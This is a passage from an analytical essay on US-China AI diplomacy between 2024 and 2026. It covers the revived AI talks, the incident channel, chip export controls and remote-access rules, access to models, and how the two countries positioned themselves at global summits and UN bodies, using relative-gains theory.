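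The harm from the conflict explains much of why the two countries agreed to the truce, but less of why they revived the AI talks. The presidents did not revive the talks in Busan, even though the controls were already hurting American manufacturers by then. If the harm did lead to the talks, it probably did so indirectly. The truce made frequent summits possible, and the summits gave officials a chance to add AI to the agenda.

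The same officials handled trade and AI in New York, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meetings as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Combining the two made it easy to include AI, but it also means a trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue, as the dispute over export controls disrupted the Geneva talks.

The November chip rule is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In 2025 Washington held back an export rule for the sake of the truce, but a year later it imposed a new one while the truce was still in force. Fear of Chinese retaliation may have weakened, or American officials may have decided that keeping advanced chips from China was worth the risk. China objected to the rule but did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since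 taking power in 2012, according to Ng. China's restraint suggests that a break would have hurt China as well, though Xi also would not have wanted a quarrel to spoil a summit he was hosting.

### Whether the accords needed enforcement

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither leader's policy in the 2024 nuclear statement depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If they are right, the statement needed little enforcement. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Defense Department had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", which supports the claim about American policy. Beijing's reasons are less visible, but a government that keeps tight political control over its armed forces is unlikely to want to delegate a nuclear launch to software.

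The statement may still have been useful, because a public promise makes a reversal more embarrassing and each side may have learned something from hearing the other make it. But the statement is weak evidence that the two governments can restrain each other, because there is no sign that either gave up something it wanted.

A stronger promise would be harder to keep. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested adding detailed red lines for AI in nuclear command and communications because he considered a total ban unrealistic. Warning systems illustrate the difficulty. A human might make the final decision to launch after an AI system has told him that missiles are on their way and that he has four minutes to respond. His country would have kept its 2024 promise, but its rival might not be reassured. To agree on what such systems may do, the two governments would need to know more about each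 other's command networks than they are likely to reveal.

A government whose AI has accidentally broken into a foreign network has a good reason to report it through the incident channel, because its rival might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Nobody therefore needs to punish governments for staying silent. But a real attacker could also use the channel to claim that its attack was an accident.

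Suppose China detects 100 serious intrusions by American AI systems, 50 of them accidents and 50 attacks. If Washington reports every accident and never lies, China can be sure that a call means an accident. If Washington also calls after half of the attacks and claims they were accidents, China receives 75 calls, and two thirds of them are true. If Washington calls after every attack, China learns nothing from a call. Washington can restore some trust by doing something that would hurt an attacker, such as shutting down the system at once or handing over records of what it did. The channel therefore depends more on a way to verify the caller's story than on punishment.

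Better monitoring does not explain the revival well, because reviving the channel did not require a new inspection method. Monitoring may matter more later if officials want to check each other's reports.

If the understanding on human involvement in military decisions exists in the form Bessent described, it is the accord most likely to need enforcement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. An army that waits for a human to approve each strike could lose to one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to cheat. Outsiders would also struggle to tell a commander who weighs a machine's recommendations from one who approves them all. Liao warned that under the pressure of war, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions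 must stay with people. The understanding may be vague and unwritten because neither side expected to be able to enforce anything stricter.

### The trade truce as a test

The record weakens the idea that a new leader or better monitoring revived the talks. It also gives little support to the view that the two governments spent two years holding out for better terms, because the terms they accepted in 2026 settled so little. They did disagree about terms. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wrote in May that China would not be "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. But the governments avoided that dispute by agreeing to discuss "risks and benefits" without deciding who would set the standards. If they try to write common testing rules, the standoff Fearon describes, in which each side holds out for better terms, becomes much more likely.

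The record does not show how much the resumption of talks owed to new beliefs about AI, to domestic pressure or to a costlier trade war. By September 2026 Mythos had alarmed some officials, American executives and lawmakers were asking for a safety framework, and both governments had reasons to protect the truce. Any of these could have led to a dialogue that required little of either government and left American AI companies free to continue their work. Concern about relative gains remains a good explanation for why the accords avoided limits, even if it does not explain when the talks resumed.

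The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which may help to separate some of these causes. If it collapses and officials keep meeting about AI, they probably fear AI enough to talk about it during a trade war. If the meetings stop too, they probably depended on the truce. A renewal would be less informative, because the dialogue would be expected to continue under either explanation. In that case, it would be more useful to watch whether anyone uses the channel after the next serious AI incident.

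## Agreements on chips, computing power and access to models

Deals on chips and models are a better test of how much Washington and Beijing fear each other's gains than the accords they reached in 2026, which required little of either government. A government that lets a foreign company buy chips, rent computing power or use an advanced model hands over some of the capability the two sides are competing for, so if relative gains matter anywhere in AI, they should matter here.

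The supplier can also enforce these deals to some extent by cutting off supply, which works better for rented chips than for sold ones. Suppose a Chinese company has the use of 1,000 chips that will last four years, and after six months American officials discover that it is breaking the terms. If it bought the chips, it can still get 3,500 chip-years of work out of them. If it rented them from a data centre in Malaysia, the data centre can cut it off after 500 chip-years. A government that worried only about cheating would therefore rather let China rent chips than buy them. Even renting carries some risk, because the company can copy and keep any model it trained in those six months.

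China can't rely on a supply that Washington can stop, so Beijing has a reason to discourage purchases even when Washington permits them.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, capped chip exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule (BIS, 2025).

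Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal and steps to tighten other chip controls (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). American industry and several foreign partners had protested against the rule, according to an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

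Trump dropped Biden's policy within four months, which fits the view that preferences changed. But his administration also promised a replacement, and the one it issued in November 2026 again required licences for chips going to third countries. The title of one legal commentary, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), likens the new rule to Biden's. The two rules differ a good deal, since Biden's would have limited how many chips most countries could have, while Trump's mainly concerns who uses them. Still, two presidents who disagreed about the AI race both regulated chips far from China to keep them out of Chinese hands, which suggests that they faced the same problem.

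Policy on direct sales to China changed more often. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026, a new rule let officials decide case by case whether to license sales of chips such as the more powerful H200, which they had until then presumed they would refuse (Federal Register, 2026).

The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The rule also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. BIS wrote that it intended these conditions to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply.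 It expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

The cap is about as close as a regulation can come to a formula for relative gains. It keeps China from overtaking the United States by buying H200s, but still lets China reduce the American proportional lead. Suppose American firms hold 80 units of AI computing power and Chinese firms hold 20 (invented figures). If American firms then buy 20 units of H200s, Nvidia may sell China up to 10. The United States would end up with 100 units to China's 30, a lead of 3.3 to 1. Without the exports, its lead would have been 5 to 1.

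Supporters of exports can reply that Chinese firms would otherwise buy the 10 units from Huawei. The lead would then be 3.3 to 1 whether or not the United States sold, and refusing would only lose it the revenue. If they are right, even a government that cares a lot about relative gains should sell. So Washington could have adopted the January rule while still worrying about China's gains. It may only have changed its mind about whether refusing to sell would hold China back.

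According to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), Beijing still discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, perhaps because Washington could cut off the supply or because Beijing wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

### Renting instead of buying

While direct sales stalled, Chinese companies found another way to use American chips. They could not lawfully buy the best ones, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

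The November 2026 rule targeted this practice. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites. If a foreign data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew who they were, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

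BIS described the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. It claimed that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. On this account, Washington had always wanted to keep its best chips from China, and the new rule closed a gap that cloud computing had opened.

The account is plausible but doesn't explain why BIS acted when it did. The gap had been open for years, and BIS knew about it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised companies that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It acted without them in November, even though any real legal constraint would still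 have applied.

The rule also differs from what fear of cheating alone would predict. Washington restricted chip rentals, which are easier to cut off than sales, ten months after it had made direct sales easier. One likely reason is concern about relative gains, because Chinese firms could rent better chips than they could buy. Another is the difficulty of monitoring, as a data centre operator in Johor may know less about its customers than Nvidia knows about a buyer in Shanghai.

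Washington's policy on direct sales allowed case-by-case review for the H200 but refused the more powerful Blackwell. Monitoring can't account for this difference, because customs officers can count both chips equally well and the same laboratories could test both. The chips differ mainly in how much the buyer gains.

An exemption in the November rule bears on the dispute between Grieco and Powell. It lets Chinese companies rent unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, provided that the systems do nothing else and someone files a report. Better recommendations make a Chinese retailer more money. A government that disliked China's gains for their own sake, as k in Grieco's formula implies, should object to this too, whereas one that feared how China might use its gains would object much less, since better shopping suggestions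 do little for an army.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Extra profit can eventually pay for weapons, which is how trade becomes dangerous in Powell's account. American chip makers also had an obvious commercial reason to ask for the exemption. The exemption is easy to abuse, because chips used to recommend videos could also train a model. Washington accepted this risk, which suggests that it worried less about small-scale cheating than about large gains in the wrong fields.

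### Which partners get the chips

The United States might decide how generous to be with a partner based on alliances, the danger the partner could pose with the chips, or payment. The table shows how Washington has treated different partners.

| Partner | Relation to the United States | Terms for advanced chips, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Treaty ally | Exempt from Biden's caps; Nvidia announced 260,000 Blackwell chips |
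| United Arab Emirates | Defence partner and large investor | No licence for the government and listed companies |
| Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil | Thailand is a treaty ally | Licence, with an exception for American-owned firms |
| China | Rival | H200 and weaker chips case by case; licence for large-scale renting |

The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed a technology agreement with Washington in May 2025, and a preliminary deal that year allowed the country to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to American military and dual-use goods. The rest of the group are NATO members and other allies, and the UAE is the only member outside the international export control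 regimes.

Under the new terms, UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, do not need a licence for advanced chips. The same is true of the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and of eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the official reasons, which include the UAE's help against Iran, its controls on sensitive trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

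Alliance with the United States is a poor guide to this list. Washington made the UAE a major defence partner in September 2024, but Biden's rule four months later still left it among the capped countries. The UAE's more recent help against Iran can't have produced the chip agreement, because the American and Israeli strikes began only in February 2026. Israel fought in that campaign but, as Freifeld noted, is not in the group. The group covers much more than chips, so exclusion from it doesn't measure chip access alone. However, the November rule also denied Israeli chip designers the "authorized" status open to designers in many allied countries. The new licence requirement applies to Thailand even though it is a US ally.

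The danger that a partner could pose explains more, but only if it includes what the partner might pass on. Malaysia and the UAE could not use a few hundred thousand chips to threaten the United States, but China could if it gained the use of them. The November rule therefore treats owners in the same country differently. A Malaysian company in Johor needs a licence for chips that an American company there can usually import without one, subject to reporting. Snidal's point that relative gains matter less among many states must be qualified here, because a middling partner becomes dangerous when it can resell to the leading state's main rival.

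This also makes monitoring hard to separate from relative gains, since Washington worries about leaks only because of who would benefit. In the UAE, Washington relied on a list of named companies and an American export control officer based there. The two Emirati AI companies on the list must also become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. If they become American, part of the UAE's gain becomes an American gain, which plays the same role as B's payment to A in the earlier example.

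Money probably helps explain why the UAE did so much better than other small states, since an official list of reasons includes $1 trillion of investment. But Saudi Arabia has also promised enormous investments and did not get into the group. And if Washington cared only about money, it would have sold Blackwell chips to China, potentially its most profitable customer. States seem to qualify on security grounds, though money may affect which of them go first.

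Critics also suspect a private payment. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that the Emirati royal behind G42 and the investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). One sentence in the 17-page July rule provides for favourable review of MGX's applications. None of this proves that the business ties led to that sentence. A record of who added it, and when, would be better evidence.

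### Access to models

Unlike a chip, a model can be shared without the supplier losing it. How much control the supplier keeps depends on the form of access. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has handed them over, but it can immediately cut off customers who send questions to a model running on the company's own computers. A government institute can learn what a model can do by testing it before release, without receiving a copy.

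The theories predict that governments will be strictest about sharing model weights, because they fear a rival's gains. Testing should be the easiest to agree on, at least among friendly states, because it transfers the least. The American record roughly fits these predictions. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart. China had no part in the arrangement. Anthropic's later refusal to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos also fits, though that decision was made by a company with its own reputation and liability to consider.

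American rules on model weights fit less well. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced this control and formally removed it in November 2026. Weights are the hardest form of access for a supplier to take back, so a government that feared China's gains would probably have kept the control.

The administration may have dropped the control on model weights because it added little. American companies with the most capable closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons and would not willingly send them to a Chinese competitor. The control would matter more if a leading American company wanted to publish its best model, as some have done with weaker ones. Another possible explanation is that the administration disliked the whole rule because it was Biden's and, in its view, burdened industry,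 so it dropped the weights control along with the rest.

The November rule did restrict some access to models indirectly. BIS interpreted "for an entity" broadly enough to include a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. According to Holland & Knight, exporters therefore have to ask more about what a data centre's customers do. For example, if a Singaporean firm rents a large number of American chips in Malaysia and uses them to run a model for a Chinese bank, the arrangement could require a licence even though the bank never handles the chips. Washington thus dropped its control on model files and extended its control over the machines, at least partly because machines are easier to count and to cut off.

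### Talks and curbs in the same week

The November rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI. This allows a comparison across issues between the same two governments on the same day. Relative gains explain the difference well. Chips add far more to a rival's strength than a call about a runaway AI system does, so Washington had no reason to trade one for the other.

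Relative gains are a better explanation for the contrast between issues than ease of monitoring, mainly because Washington will not sell China Blackwell chips. If monitoring were the deciding factor, Washington would sell China any chip it could count. The two explanations otherwise give similar answers, since a hotline also needs less checking than a ban on hidden customers.

The contrast could also come from different domestic groups, with diplomats behind the talks and security officials behind the curbs. In its official announcement, BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually name someone else as the author of their regulations, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

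That split is evidence for the importance of domestic groups, but it doesn't explain the contrast between talks and curbs, since Bessent's Treasury worked on both. It does more to explain why chip policy changed between January and November. In January the supporters of exports got the H200 rule they wanted. By November their opponents had more influence, even though Lutnick, who favoured selling, still ran the department that had to publish the result.

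Pressure from both parties had weakened the exporters' side by then. The Democrats had just won Congress, and Morrison Foerster reported predictions that the new Congress would examine the administration's chip policy closely. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and called China America's "foremost enemy".

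The most dramatic pressure came from Nvidia. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and Nvidia partner, of using her contact with Jensen Huang to gather information for Beijing. He resigned on 12 November, three days before BIS announced the rule.

The central allegation remains unproven. China rejected it, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security information or company secrets. According to *How Jensen Huang fell*, the attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not determined whether the woman was a spy, although the FBI was investigating. Singapore's inquiry concerned suspected commercial offences, not espionage. Megaspeed had also faced claims that it was shipping restricted chips to China.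 The Associated Press reported that the company said there was no evidence of this and promised to cooperate with investigators.

Officials must have begun drafting the rule before the scandal. The text runs to 132 pages and covers chip design, packaging and data centres on several continents, and they could hardly have written it in a fortnight. Some in the government were also already worried about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had received a classified warning about the company in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), a summary of a report in The National. Bessent said that several agencies, including his own, had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why Commerce had done nothing.

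The scandal could still have decided when the rule came out. Whether or not the allegation is true, it removed the industry's most effective lobbyist and put the department most sympathetic to him on the defensive. If the allegation is true, officials also learned something about how badly the old controls were failing, and the policy changed partly because their beliefs did. If it is false, they tightened the controls for a bad reason, and an analyst who looked only at the policy would have wrongly inferred that the danger from China had grown.

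A dated draft would help settle this. If the Treasury had a nearly complete text in the summer and Commerce was blocking it, the scandal or the election probably broke the deadlock. If Commerce had already agreed to the rule before 29 October, neither explains much. Commerce, the losing side, also keeps some influence over how the rule works in practice, because data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence from BIS, which is still part of Commerce.

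## Global summits and United Nations bodies

Chip licences apply to particular sellers and buyers, and Washington can withdraw them. The global agreements on AI cover far more countries but commit each one to much less. The table shows whether the United States and China joined the main agreements, what members agreed to do, and whether anyone could check that they did it.

| Agreement or body | United States | China | What members undertook | Checks on members |
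|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Study the risks, write their own policies, meet again | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Link their safety institutes and share test methods "as appropriate" | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | Stayed out | Joined | Support open, inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | Nothing concrete | None |
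| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Took part | Took part | Talk | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Stayed out | Joined | Promote cooperation on AI | None announced |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but a government could keep these promises without doing anything new.

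On the summit's second day, ten of the countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The wider group had agreed that there was a danger, but only a smaller group of partners took on the technical work. Fear of a rival's gains could explain this division, because tests reveal a model's abilities and weaknesses, but so could ordinary distrust.

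The same ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither, and the wording can't be the whole explanation. Beijing might well have refused to endorse the leaders' promise to promote "democratic values", but the ministers' statement left that phrase out, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it. China had also accepted references to human rights at Bletchley.

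The ministers in Seoul planned to propose thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, in time for the next summit in Paris. Outsiders could have measured models against such thresholds. The Paris statement's priorities included jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration, but not the thresholds (HRD, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). The statement also covered only civil uses of AI (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). EU governments unanimously approved it as a non-binding instrument four days before the summit opened (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2025).

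China, France and India were among the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

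A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China. The declaration had 88 backers at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

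The United States refused the Paris statement and accepted the one from New Delhi. Trump was president both times, so the statements' terms are a better explanation than a change of president. The Paris signatories called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against market concentration, which is awkward for the country with the largest AI companies. The New Delhi signatories stressed economic growth and respect for national sovereignty. A government could reject the first statement and accept the second without changing its aims.

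The United States may have refused to sign the Paris statement because it feared that vague wording would later become a standard, or because it wanted to show voters and other governments its position. Fear of cheating can't explain the refusal, since the statement imposed no obligations that a government could break. Concern about relative gains doesn't explain it well either, because an American signature would not have given any other government chips or models.

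### The network of safety institutes

The ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to form a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models (Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent on AI Safety*). Members intended to share information about models and to create tests together, where appropriate, but nobody checks whether the governments keep their promises to one another.

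In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This fits the narrower view of AI safety that Werbach attributed to the Trump administration.

But the American centre kept testing AI models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The new president had therefore changed less than the names alone would suggest.

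### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. Nearly 170 states attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The United States took part at working level. A second meeting will follow in New York in May 2027, and the assembly has so far provided for none after that.

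The UN has given a separate scientific panel a three-year term. It selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). In its preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel provides evidence for governments to use and does not carry out inspections.

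Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. Many of the states were mainly concerned with getting access to AI. EJIL: Talk! found more common ground on access, and governments were the only group in the UN's consultations to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

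China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and none had announced before then that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no duties for members and no means of checking on them.

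A week later, participants in a Brookings discussion described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought few African countries had joined, although Reuters counted ten.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump told leaders of the 21-member Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

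*APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Xi compared APEC's members to passengers in the same boat and urged them to keep trade and technology open. In July he had warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

Trump was pursuing bilateral accords with Xi at the same time, so he seemed willing to cooperate with his main rival but not with the rest of the world.

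The contrast is smaller than it looks, because none of those accords requires an American company to slow down. Trump's APEC speech did not rule out a hotline with many countries, so he may have cared more about what each agreement would do than how many states would join it.

It is unclear whether Trump objects to regulation or to the number of states involved. Washington's willingness to offer the incident channel to every APEC member, rather than to China alone, would show that he objects to regulation. A refusal would show that the number of states matters.

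### Why Washington prefers to deal with China directly

Washington doesn't seem to find a global forum easier than a deal with its closest competitor, although Snidal's finding that relative gains obstruct cooperation less when there are more states implies that it should. One reason may be that the benefits of a global rule are unevenly spread.

Suppose a rule on advanced models makes every country 5 points safer, but the United States loses 4 points of progress, China loses 2, and other countries lose none. The United States then gains 1 point overall, China gains 3, and each other country gains 5. If the United States compares itself only with China, its utility in Grieco's formula is 1 − 2k, and it accepts the rule if k is below 0.5. If it also counts ten other countries as rivals, the average gain of the eleven rivals is about 4.8, and it accepts only if k is below about 0.26.

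In the earlier example, adding State C made cooperation easier because C gained nothing. Here each additional country becomes safer without sharing the burden, so adding countries makes the rule harder to accept. This effect matters only if Washington objects to those countries' gains, and an American president seems very unlikely to reject a rule because it also makes a small country such as Uruguay safer. If Washington compares its gains only with China's, relative gains give it no reason to prefer one forum to the other.

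Monitoring should be simpler between two governments. Two states form one pair to monitor, while 21 form 210, and in a larger group each state may leave it to others to punish a cheat. But few countries have companies that build the most capable models, so inspectors enforcing a global rule would spend most of their time in the same two countries that a bilateral deal would cover. Neither the bilateral accords nor the summit declarations provide for inspection. Easier monitoring would explain a preference for a bilateral pause on AI development, but not for a bilateral dialogue.

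Perhaps the Trump administration simply dislikes international bodies. Werbach wrote in November 2025 that the administration had attacked other countries and multinational organisations that sought to coordinate rules on AI. It refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after taking office, which also suggests that the change of leadership played a part.

However, the same administration launched its own international initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other goods that AI needs. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. On 15 November, four days before Trump denounced "globalist" rules, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Any hostility from the administration is toward bodies that regulate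 AI or that it doesn't lead, not toward agreements among many states.

Bargaining power explains this distinction better. Every government has an equal seat at the UN dialogue, and many want access to technology that American companies control. In talks with China, or with partners that want its chips, the United States can offer or withhold something from each. China does better in a large forum, where developing countries share its demand for access. Just Security likewise describes China's support for multilateral cooperation as formed in opposition to American export controls. Each country therefore seems to favour the forum where it is stronger.

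The General Assembly can't force the United States to regulate its companies, so at most Washington is avoiding pressure and texts that it would have to reject in public. Bargaining power also can't explain why Biden's government joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations when it had much the same advantages. The change of president remains the better explanation for that difference, whether the two presidents wanted different things or disagreed about what global rules would do.

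Offering a UN agreement written on American terms would test which of the two explanations is right. A government that cared only about its bargaining position should accept, while one that disliked the UN itself should still refuse.

### Middle powers

Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea all changed leaders between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, and all four backed both declarations (ThePrint, 2026, for New Delhi). Britain signed in Bletchley and Seoul under Rishi Sunak and refused in Paris after Keir Starmer replaced him, but Starmer's government then signed in New Delhi. Support for such weak declarations reveals little about what a country would accept if it had to give something up, but it gives no sign that middle powers' positions depend mainly on who leads them.

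India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held office throughout. His government signed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul, co-hosted the Paris summit, and hosted the one in New Delhi. In November 2026 it joined the American declaration on sensitive technologies. The Daily Jagran reports that India prefers flexible rules to strict, uniform ones and still has trouble getting access to powerful models. Since its leader did not change, that need for access is a plausible reason for India's move towards the American group. But India has not chosen a side, and it also hosted the 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, where Xi proposed a shared open-source AI community.

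The EU signed at all four summits and joined Pax Silica in June 2026 despite its stated concern for human rights. According to Brookings, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. European governments that want stricter rules than the US does can still need US permission to use the models they want to regulate.

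Kazakhstan gives the clearest sign that access to technology matters. It joined the US-led Pax Silica in late June 2026 and became a founding member of China's organisation three weeks later. This suggests that it wanted technology from whoever would supply it, since a government that had adopted either country's view of AI governance would have had little reason to join both.

Access to chips does not explain every choice. Indonesia and Brazil joined China's organisation four months before Washington required licences for exporting advanced chips to either country, so that rule can't have been why they joined. Singapore faced the same requirement and signed the American declaration the week the requirement took effect.
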